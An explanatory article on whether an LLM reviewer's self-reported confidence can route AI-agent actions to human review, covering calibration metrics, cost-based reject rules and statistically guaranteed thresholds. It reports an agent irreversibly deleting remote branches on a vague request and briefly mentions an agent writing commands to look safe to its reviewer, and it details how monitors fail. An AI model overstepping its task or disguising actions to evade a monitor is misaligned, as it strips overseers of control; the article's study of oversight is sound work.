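# Whether an LLM reviewer's self-reported confidence can decide when humans must look

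## What a reviewer model reports and how its confidence is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending requests over the network. The traditional safeguard is to have a person approve each action before it runs. But agents propose far more actions than anyone will read carefully, so developers have begun to use a second model call, the reviewer (some papers say critic, judge or monitor), to judge each action before it runs. People then see only some of the actions. An attractive way to choose which ones is to have the reviewer report how sure it is of each decision and show people the decisions with the lowest numbers. This rule can only be as good as the number it uses, and researchers use the word "confidence" for several different numbers.

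### One action, from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer in the company's coding agent and includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a code project, and they can be stored locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local branches.

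In Claude Code, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading, run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. Other actions, such as a deletion on a server, go to the reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. A fast first pass outputs a single word, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the output is "yes", a second pass reviews the same material with written reasoning and decides. If the second pass blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, such as working only on local branches. The system stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session.

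No confidence number appears anywhere on that path. A design that relies on confidence differs in the last step: the reviewer returns "allow" or "block" together with a number, and if the number is too low the command waits until the user has looked at it. In *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small and fast decision model, the rule takes this form:

$$\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{the model's own decision} & \text{if confidence} \ge \tau \\ \text{defer} & \text{if confidence} < \tau \end{cases}$$

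Here $\tau$ is the threshold, and escalation means handing the case to a human. *GLiDE* distinguishes escalation from abstention, in which the model can answer "I don't know". Training determines when the model gives that answer, while whoever runs the system sets the threshold and can adjust it at any time without changing the model. An application can use both escalation and abstention.

### Verdict, risk score, confidence

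A reviewer can return at least three things about the branch deletion. The verdict is its decision to allow or block the action. The risk score estimates how likely or how severe the harm would be. The confidence estimates the probability that the verdict is right. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which describes a system that intercepts agents' commands, defines a reviewer as a function that takes the history and the proposed action and returns four separate outputs: a verdict, a risk level on a five-step scale from none to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation.

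The verdict, risk score and confidence are easy to confuse because in a simple case the risk score determines the other two. Suppose the risk score is a probability of harm $p$, and the reviewer blocks whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Then the confidence is $\max(p, 1-p)$. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for yes-or-no decisions in its system for sharing work between a model and a human. A risk score of 5% gives an "allow" with 95% confidence, and a risk score of 95% gives a "block" with the same confidence. The lowest possible confidence is 50%, at a risk score of 50%, because a pure guess between two verdicts is right half the time.

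Cautious systems, though, block at risk scores below 50%. If wrongly allowing a deletion does far more harm than wrongly blocking one, it makes sense to block at a risk score of 30%, even though the action is probably harmless. The reviewer's confidence that the action is harmful then differs from its confidence that blocking is the right decision, so a system that logs only one of these numbers has to label which one it is.

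The distinction affects how the system should handle an action. Suppose the reviewer gives the branch deletion a risk score of 50% because the wording fits local and remote branches equally well. The user can settle that in seconds, so escalation is worth the interruption. Now suppose the agent proposes to post an access token on a public website, and the reviewer judges this harmful with 95% confidence. Asking the user would interrupt them and add very little information, so the system can block the action and let the agent try something else. If the system escalates actions the reviewer is uncertain about, the user sees only the branch deletion. If it instead escalates actions above a risk threshold, the user sees both actions at a threshold of 40%, but only the token post at 60%.

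Existing guards treat the two policies differently. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Bangla-language prompts, has a threshold for each. It refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, then sends any remaining prompt to review if its most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less. With only two labels, these rules would never send a prompt to review, because any prompt uncertain enough to qualify would have a probability of at least 0.45 for "unsafe" and would already have been refused. *DreamGuard* (2026), which checks agents' actions step by step, uses a single "hold" outcome for both low-confidence evidence and risk that has built up over earlier steps, so an operator who sees only "hold" cannot tell which of the two occurred.

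Severity complicates both policies. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. The two errors may be equally likely, but only the first can be undone. The researchers argue for estimating how much expected value is gained by stepping in rather than letting the agent continue, which can't be calculated from the probability of failure alone.

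### Where the number comes from

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of language-model judges in three ways, each of which can also be used for a model that reviews actions.

The cheapest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The number or phrase that the model writes in reply is called verbalized confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to each of its multiple-choice questions that begins "You must also give a probability that your answer is correct". It asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess among four options. For a reviewer with two verdicts, the guessing level would be 50. Asking costs almost nothing extra and works with any model, including those that a company offers only through a paid interface. The wording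 matters because a prompt that asks how likely the action is to be harmful produces a risk score instead. A program that reads that score as confidence will escalate a harmless file listing scored 3 and accept any verdict scored 97 without human review.

A second signal lies in the model's arithmetic. Before it emits a word, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a reviewer that answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether to block, the calculation needs only two of them:

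$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}} + e^{l_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max\big(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no})\big)$$

Logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" give $p(\text{yes}) = 0.82$, so the reviewer blocks with a logit-based confidence of 82%. This method takes a single run of the model, but the provider has to expose token probabilities, and many do not. If the reviewer writes out its reasoning before the verdict, this confidence instead measures how firmly the verdict follows from that reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

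The remaining method is to run the reviewer several times with some randomness and count its verdicts. Tian and colleagues draw ten answers, take the majority as the verdict and use the majority's share as the confidence, so seven blocks and three allows make a block at 70%. This requires ten runs and measures confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. Verdicts are easier to compare than the agent's own actions would be, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two differently written database queries may return the same result. However, repetition measures consistency rather than correctness. A reviewer that always misreads "clean up old branches" as permission to delete remote ones will answer "allow" all ten times and score 100%.

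Some systems produce the confidence number by other means. The rule-based part of Yang's *AgentTrust* assigns 0.97 when a known multi-step attack pattern appears, 0.95 when an action both matches a danger pattern and violates a policy rule, 0.80 when only one of these is true, and 0.60 when neither is. Yang chose the constants to rise with the strength of the evidence of danger. An ordinary harmless command therefore gets an "allow" with a confidence of 0.60, and an operator who escalated everything below 0.70 would receive every action in which the system had found nothing wrong.

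### Ten reviewed actions

The actions and figures in the table below are invented. Two reviewers, A and B, judged ten proposals from a coding agent. They reached the same verdicts and differed only in the confidence they reported. For B, the table also gives the risk score, expressed as the probability of harm.

| | Proposed action | Harmful? | Verdict | A's confidence | B's confidence | B's risk score |
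|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test suite | no | allow | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | List the remote branches | no | allow | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | Reformat the source files | no | allow | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | Install a package the project already lists | no | allow | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | Push to the session's own branch | no | allow | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 6 | Download public documentation | no | allow | 90% | 98% | 2% |
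| 7 | Delete a merged local branch | no | allow | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| 8 | Restart a development server | no | allow | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| 9 | Post an access token on a public site | yes | block | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | Delete remote branches by pattern | yes | allow | 90% | 95% | 5% |

Some measures use only the verdicts. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here two in ten. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer allows, here one of two, or 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here none of eight. Anthropic uses the statistical names for the last two, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here nine of ten, or 90%, which makes the reviewer look much better than its miss rate does.

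The gap between those two figures widens as harm gets rarer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Refusals give an idea of how rare harmful actions are, though the two are not the same. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer that allows everything and reports 99.9% confidence each time will be right 99.9% of the time. Its confidence will match its accuracy exactly, but its miss rate will be 100%.

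A reviewer is calibrated if, among all verdicts to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Reviewer A reported 90% confidence ten times and was right nine times, so it is perfectly calibrated on this small sample. Reviewer B was right on the same nine verdicts but reported an average confidence of 97.6%, so it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch as a weighted average. Verdicts are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin is weighted by the number of verdicts it holds. With the usual ten bins of equal width, all ten verdicts fall in the top bin, and ECE is 0 for A and 7.6 percentage points for B. If each distinct confidence value gets its own bin, A's ECE stays at 0 but B's rises to 11.4 points. Lin and colleagues warn that binning choices like this can reverse the ranking of methods.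 In practice, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 39 points for the stated confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, when it judged pairs of answers.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model minimises its expected score by reporting its true estimate, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the measure. A scores 0.0900 and B scores 0.0907.

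A does better on both measures, even though it gave every verdict the same confidence and B gave its lowest confidence to the one wrong verdict. AUROC captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance, and B's is 1, the maximum.

Once a threshold is set, coverage is the share of cases the system decides without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With a threshold of 96%, B's system decides nine of the ten actions alone and escalates the remote deletion, for a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 0. No threshold gives A's system the same result. It decides every case at any threshold up to 90%, with a selective risk of 10%, and decides none at higher thresholds.

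With B's risk scores, the two escalation policies also send the user different actions. Escalating every action with a risk score above one half sends the access-token action, which the reviewer was going to block anyway, and lets the remote deletion run. Escalating the least certain verdict sends the deletion. A risk threshold of 5% would send both, so escalating by risk score can also catch the deletion if the operator sets the threshold far below the score at which the verdict changes. Under either policy the user still has to recognise the danger, so the actual benefit depends on the human catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions shown to a human that the human stops.

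### Calibration and discrimination

Reviewer A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help identify which verdicts a human should check, while reviewer B's confidence is too high but always lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. This ability to rank wrong verdicts below right ones is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

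A decomposition from 1973, which Lin and colleagues summarise, explains why the two Brier scores are so close. It splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on overall accuracy. The accuracy term is 0.09 for both reviewers. A has no penalty and no credit. B gets the largest possible credit, 0.09, and a penalty of 0.0907, most of it for reporting 95% on the verdict that was wrong. B's credit and penalty happen to almost cancel, which leaves its score close to A's.

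Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which cases a human should review. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so a rescaling that preserves the order selects the same cases once the threshold is adjusted to match. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that such rescaling doesn't change accuracy on the selected cases, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) concludes that summary measures of selective prediction therefore test discrimination, not calibration. Given enough past verdicts with known outcomes, an operator can learn that "95%" from B is a warning sign and relabel its inflated scale. Relabelling cannot help A, because its scores don't rank the cases. Calibration is still useful because it lets an operator choose a threshold directly from the stated confidence, without first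 learning what the reviewer's "95%" means in practice.

Real models fall between A and B. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. If B's confidence in the remote deletion in the table rose from 95% to 97%, its AUROC would drop to 0.78. Catching the bad verdict would then take a threshold that also sends the user actions 7, 8 and 9, so the user would read four cases to find one bad verdict. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only from 0.95 upward. On factual questions, withholding an answer means staying silent. For a reviewer, the same loss would be correct verdicts that a person has to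 check.

Neither property can be inferred from a model's accuracy. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly, 82.7%, and had an ECE of 8.6 points. GPT-5 at its standard setting answered 76.6% correctly but had a lower ECE, 6.7 points.

### Three views of what the number can do

Researchers and developers disagree about how much routing should depend on such a score. Some argue that a threshold can have a proven limit on its error rate even if the raw score is not calibrated, because the guarantee comes from past cases with known answers. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold so that the combined error rate of model and human stays below a limit the user chooses, assuming the human's answers are correct. *CORA* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a phone's screen. A trained model scores the risk of each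 proposed action, and a statistical procedure converts a "harm budget" into a threshold.

Other systems route by verdicts and rules. Anthropic's count of refusals and the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe both work this way, without a confidence score. That reviewer approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment, and repeated denials stop the run.

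The strongest reason to doubt stated confidence comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). In the four models it tested, stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. On this view, a written "95%" describes what the model is about to do and should not be treated as a measurement of its error rate. An earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this doubt. It traced stated confidence to an evaluation that the model forms while it answers, and found that this reflects more than token probabilities alone. The first paper also found that calibrated token probabilities track correctness more closely than stated confidence does, so the doubt applies most to reviewers that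 write out their confidence.

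## The case for confidence thresholds with a proven error rate

A threshold can control errors even if a reviewer's "95%" doesn't mean it is right 95% of the time. Suppose an operator takes several hundred past verdicts that people have checked, sorts them by the reviewer's confidence, and counts the errors above each possible cut-off. If very few verdicts above some cut-off were wrong, and future actions come from the same source as the past ones, then few future verdicts above it will be wrong. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on that future error rate, with a stated chance that the true rate is higher.

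The argument assumes nothing about how the reviewer arrives at its confidence. Kumaran's doubt about what the number measures therefore doesn't undermine it, provided that most wrong verdicts get lower confidence than most right ones. If they don't, and the reviewer errs more often than the operator will accept, then almost certainly no cut-off will pass and people will have to review everything, which is safe but expensive.

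### When a human look is worth its cost

The oldest rule for placing the cut-off comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general form of this rule, which is that a classifier should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the penalty for declining.

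For an agent's action, the rule takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is harmful. Allowing it costs $H$ if it is harmful, blocking it costs $B$ if it is harmless, and asking a human costs $L$ either way. Assume that the human never errs, so that asking costs nothing beyond $L$. The expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } pH \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B \qquad \text{ask: } L$$

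Asking is the cheapest option when $L < pH$ and $L < (1-p)B$, which gives a band of probabilities:

$$\frac{L}{H} < p < 1 - \frac{L}{B}$$

The reviewer should allow actions below the band and block those above it. Suppose a harmful action costs \$10,000, a wrongful block \$20 and a human review \$2. The band then runs from a 0.02% to a 90% probability of harm.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
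|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | \$1 | \$20.00 | \$2 | allow |
| 0.1% | \$10 | \$19.98 | \$2 | ask |
| 50% | \$5,000 | \$10 | \$2 | ask |
| 95% | \$9,500 | \$1 | \$2 | block |

To act alone, the reviewer needs 99.98% confidence for an "allow" but only 90% for a "block", so a single threshold for both verdicts would be wrong for at least one of them. An action that the reviewer considers 99.9% safe still goes to a human, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing \$10,000 is an expected loss of \$10, which is more than the \$2 cost of human review. The reviewer can block an action it considers 95% likely to be harmful without human review, because a wrongful block costs so little. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a rule with one threshold when the two kinds of error cost the same and two when they do not.

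At the lower edge of the band, 5,000 looks at \$2 each prevent one harm of \$10,000, so the operator just breaks even. Looks at more doubtful actions prevent more harm per dollar. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) makes the same point with Chow's trade-off curve, whose slope equals the threshold. On that curve, the first rejections remove the most errors, and each further one removes fewer. The band also depends heavily on the price of a look. If a look cost \$20, the same as a wrongful block, the band would disappear and the reviewer would do better to decide every case alone. The band also narrows if the human sometimes misses the harm, because each look is then worth less.

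The rule needs the true $p$, which is hard to obtain. Near the lower edge, the reviewer must distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk, and a reviewer that answers in whole percentages, as in *Confidence Bench*, cannot express the difference. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class does better.

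The rule depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same answer, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. We can use checked cases to find where the threshold belongs in the reviewer's ranking.

### From known probabilities to checked cases

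Few operators can quantify every kind of harm, and many would rather set a limit on errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's cost-based approach with one that caps the selective risk (the error rate among cases decided without a human) and maximises coverage within that limit.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this problem selective classification and the exchange between error and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. They mainly analysed the noise-free case, in which one of the available models fits the truth exactly and a classifier can avoid every error by declining uncertain cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) made the idea practical for neural networks with a method that takes a trained network and rejects enough inputs to keep its error rate within a limit the user chooses. They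 tested it on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, counting an error only when the right label was missing from the network's five highest-ranked labels. The method guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while the network still classified almost 60% of the test images.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, brought the method to language models that judge other models' output. Their judge reads a question and two responses and picks the better one, and a pick is right if it matches the majority of human annotators. In their paper, "escalate" means passing a case to a stronger model. Cases that even the strongest model is unsure of stay unjudged, and in a system that reviews actions those would go to a human. The guarantee is

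$$P(\text{judge agrees with humans} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $\lambda$ is the threshold, $\alpha$ is the error rate the user tolerates, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unrepresentative sample of checked cases led to a bad threshold.

### How "Trust or Escalate" works

Jung and colleagues compute the judge's confidence with a technique they call simulated annotators. They collect five example judgments from each of five human annotators. The model then judges the new case five times, each time with a different annotator's examples in its prompt, and they average the token probabilities for each of the two possible verdicts. The higher average is the confidence, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

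For GPT-4-turbo on a set of chat responses, this raised AUROC to 0.72, compared with 0.64 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence. Expected calibration error fell from about 22 points to 9.5. When the researchers replaced the annotators' judgments with coin flips, AUROC was still 0.71, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and the method's name may be misleading. This helps when the reviewer checks agents' actions, since few companies have several people's judgments of the same commands.

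The procedure chooses the threshold using a calibration set of human-labelled cases, 500 in most of the experiments. It starts at a high threshold and counts the calibration cases that clear it and the judge's errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce so few errors with probability $\delta$.

When $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, a threshold passes if 100 cases clear it and 5 of them are wrong, because the upper bound on the error rate is 9.1%. With 6 wrong, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails. Even with no errors, at least 22 cases have to clear the threshold before the bound drops below 10%, so the search has to begin at a threshold that enough cases clear.

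After each pass, the procedure lowers the threshold one step and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. This is called fixed-sequence testing. Someone who tried a hundred thresholds and picked whichever looked best might well pick one that passed by luck. The usual protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, which makes every test much harder to pass. Fixing the order and stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary, because the procedure can keep a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

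The cascade saves money by using cheap judges first. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges every case. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. All three models are now old. The procedure calibrates each later model only on the cases that earlier models forwarded, because those are the cases it will receive in use. Each of the three tests is allowed a $\delta/3$ chance of accepting a bad threshold, which keeps the chance that any of the thresholds is bad below $\delta$.

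Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with humans reached the target. With $\delta$ at 10%, a valid method should succeed in about 90% of runs or more. The table gives results for summaries of online posts (target 90% agreement) and for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots (target 85%).

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs on target | Conversations: coverage | Conversations: runs on target |
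|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the raw error count | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the result of trusting the model's self-reported confidence. In the third row, a threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration set misses it about half the time on new cases, so having checked cases isn't enough either. The tested cascade covered about as many cases and was far more reliable, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's judgments on the conversations.

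The cases it withheld were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on withheld conversations and 90.2% on the rest. Some of the cases an action reviewer would withhold may also be hard for people. For example, two colleagues could easily read the request to "clean up old branches" differently.

### What the 2026 methods add

The binomial test is strict, and strictness costs coverage. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for more automatic decisions. Their rule works like a budget. Each correct judgment above the cut-off earns a credit of $\alpha$, each wrong one uses up $1 - \alpha$, and the threshold is acceptable if the calibration set ends with a surplus of at least 1. This amounts to counting one extra error:

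$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{accepted cases}} \le \alpha$$

With a 10% limit on the error rate, *SCOPE* allows 9 errors in 100 accepted cases, while the test in *Trust or Escalate* allows 5. *SCOPE* allows more because it limits only the average error rate over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Some of those sets would give a threshold whose error rate is above the limit, and others would give one whose error rate is below it. An operator has only one calibration set, so the stricter guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is more useful if a single bad threshold could do serious damage.

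*SCOPE* also has its own confidence score, which averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair of responses, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. If the judge picks whichever response comes first, the two answers cancel out and the uncertainty is high. A single command has no second response to swap with, but a developer could reverse the order in which the prompt offers "allow" and "block".

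On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the smallest judge (Qwen2.5-7B) decided 91% of the cases when the researchers took its confidence at face value, and it was wrong on 25% of them. With *SCOPE* and a 10% limit on the error rate, it decided 25% of the cases and was wrong on 9.7% of them. At a 5% limit it decided 1.8%. Llama-3.1-70B decided 54% of the cases at the 10% limit but only 7% at the 5% limit. The guarantee still holds when a judge's confidence is poor at separating its right decisions from its wrong ones, but people then have to review nearly all of the cases.

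Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tried to improve the ranking itself. They trained a small neural network on about 3,000 additional examples per dataset to score cases where the judge agrees with humans above cases where it disagrees. The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under many selections of annotators' examples. For Mistral-7B on chat responses, AUROC rose to 0.67, from 0.58 with simulated annotators. With five examples from each of five annotators, there are 155 selections, and the judge has to run once for each, which is a lot of computation before every shell command.

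The same paper contains the evidence that most challenges this approach. Jin and colleagues reran the cascade of Jung and colleagues with newer judges on four datasets, at a target of 85% agreement. The cascade should have met the target in at least 90% of runs, but across eight combinations of judges and data, it did so in 37% to 91%. The worst results came from a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, which is arguably the closest of the four to a safety decision. Jin and colleagues' own score improved the result for every combination, but six of the eight still fell short of 90%.

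Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to cases in which higher confidence does not bring higher agreement. That explanation seems incomplete, because the fixed-sequence argument does not need a perfect ranking. A poor ranking should make the search stop early and reduce coverage, without raising the error rate above the limit. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring each run on a limited test sample, where a threshold with a true error rate just below the limit will often have a measured rate just above it. But this could hardly bring the success rate down to 37%. Whatever the cause, an operator should test a "guaranteed" threshold on a fresh set of checked actions before trusting it.

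An unsure reviewer can also look for more information before involving a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the system marks the case for human review.

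At a 20% error limit, searching raised the coverage of one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Asking the judge to reconsider without new evidence raised coverage only to 7%. Similarly, a reviewer of agents' actions could check who last used a remote branch before asking the user about deleting it.

The proof in this paper covers any pair of thresholds that the operator fixes in advance. In the main experiments, the researchers instead searched many pairs on the calibration data and took the one with the highest coverage. Average error rates stayed within the limits, but a strict proof has to account for the search. When the researchers did this with a Bonferroni correction, coverage on TriviaQA, an easier set of questions, fell from 63% to 1% at a 10% error limit, but only from 100% to 93% at a 20% limit. They consider the correction far too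 pessimistic because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases, and they are probably right. Still, the proof doesn't extend to the high coverage that the experiments found at strict limits.

All of these judges choose between two answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that the ranking deteriorates when there are more than two, because the judge has to spread its probability over all of them. Their method first builds a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. It then picks an answer from the shortlist if that answer's lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains. Fixed-sequence testing determines how large the lead must be.

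With ten candidates, a target of 81% agreement and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge of summaries, the two-stage method met the target in 97% of runs at 70% coverage. A single-stage version using the same score met it in 76% of runs at 56% coverage. The combined guarantee also assumes that a larger lead does not make the shortlist more likely to have missed the human favourite. The researchers support this assumption with data but do not prove it. The method would suit a reviewer with more outcomes than "allow" and "block", such as rewriting a command or moving it to a sandbox.

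### The assumption behind the guarantees

Every one of these proofs requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the calibration cases, each consisting of an action with its context and its correct label, and let $Z_{n+1}$ be the next case. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\pi$ of the numbers from 1 to $n+1$,

$$(Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1})$$

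where the sign means "has the same probability distribution as". In other words, someone who received all $n+1$ cases in shuffled order would have no way of telling which one was new.

*SCOPE* requires only that the cases be exchangeable. The binomial calculations in *Trust or Escalate* and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* require the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. This condition is stronger, because exchangeable cases need not be independent, although Li and colleagues treat the two conditions as the same.

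An agent's actions come in sessions, and if it misunderstands a task, its next twenty commands may all be wrong for the same reason. Five hundred labelled commands from twenty sessions therefore contain much less information than the 500 independent commands the binomial formula requires. An operator would do better to draw one command from each of 500 sessions.

The calibration set also has to come from the same users, tasks, agent and reviewer as the actions the threshold will apply to. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the model under evaluation or the judge requires recalibration. Ordinary drift in an agent's work can make the calibration set unrepresentative, and so can an agent that deliberately writes its commands to look safe.

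Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the accepted actions as a whole. Suppose 2% of them are database commands, and the reviewer gets 30% of those and 0.4% of the others wrong. The overall error rate is just under 1%, so a 1% limit is met despite the high error rate on database commands. An operator who cares about database commands needs a separate calibration set for them.

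### When harm is rare

In the experiments above, the judges disagreed with people on a fifth or a quarter of the cases, so a 10% error limit forced them to be selective. Harmful actions by an agent are much rarer. Suppose 0.2% of actions are harmful and the operator wants an error rate below 1% among the approved ones. Approving everything meets that limit and gives the highest possible coverage, so a method that maximises coverage will approve everything.

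Fixed-sequence testing does not protect against a reviewer that approves every action. In a calibration set of 500 actions, one would typically be harmful. If the reviewer approves all 500, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.95%, and the threshold passes. The operator then has a valid proof of a low error rate for a reviewer that misses every harmful action. At the prices used earlier, the 20 harmful actions in every 10,000 would cost \$200,000, while having a person read all 10,000 would cost \$20,000.

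The two error rates are related as follows:

$$\text{harmful share of approved actions} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{miss rate}}{\text{share of actions approved}}$$

If 0.2% of actions are harmful and nearly all actions are approved, a miss rate of 1% means that about 0.002% of approved actions, or one in 50,000, are harmful. An operator who wanted to reach that miss rate by limiting the share of approved actions that are harmful would have to set the limit 500 times lower than 1%.

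Defenders of thresholds can reply that the operator limited the wrong quantity. The same mathematics can directly limit the miss rate, where a miss is any harmful action that runs without a human seeing it. The operator calibrates only on harmful actions, starting with a threshold that sends nearly everything to a human and relaxing it step by step until the test fails. Approving everything would now fail immediately. Because the calculation doesn't depend on the base rate, the guarantee still holds if harm becomes more or less common, as long as the harmful actions themselves stay similar.

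This guarantee requires many examples of harm. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss among $n$ independent harmful actions would be $0.99^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The operator therefore needs 299 labelled harmful actions without a single miss. If there is one miss, the number rises to 473.

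At a base rate of 0.2%, a random sample of the agent's work would need about 150,000 actions to include 299 harmful ones, and labelling them all at \$2 each would cost about \$300,000. Labelling only the actions that the reviewer flagged would be cheaper but useless, because the sample would exclude every harmful action the reviewer missed. Staged attacks are quicker to produce, but they show only how the reviewer handles staged attacks, and 299 variations on one trick provide far less evidence than 299 independent cases.

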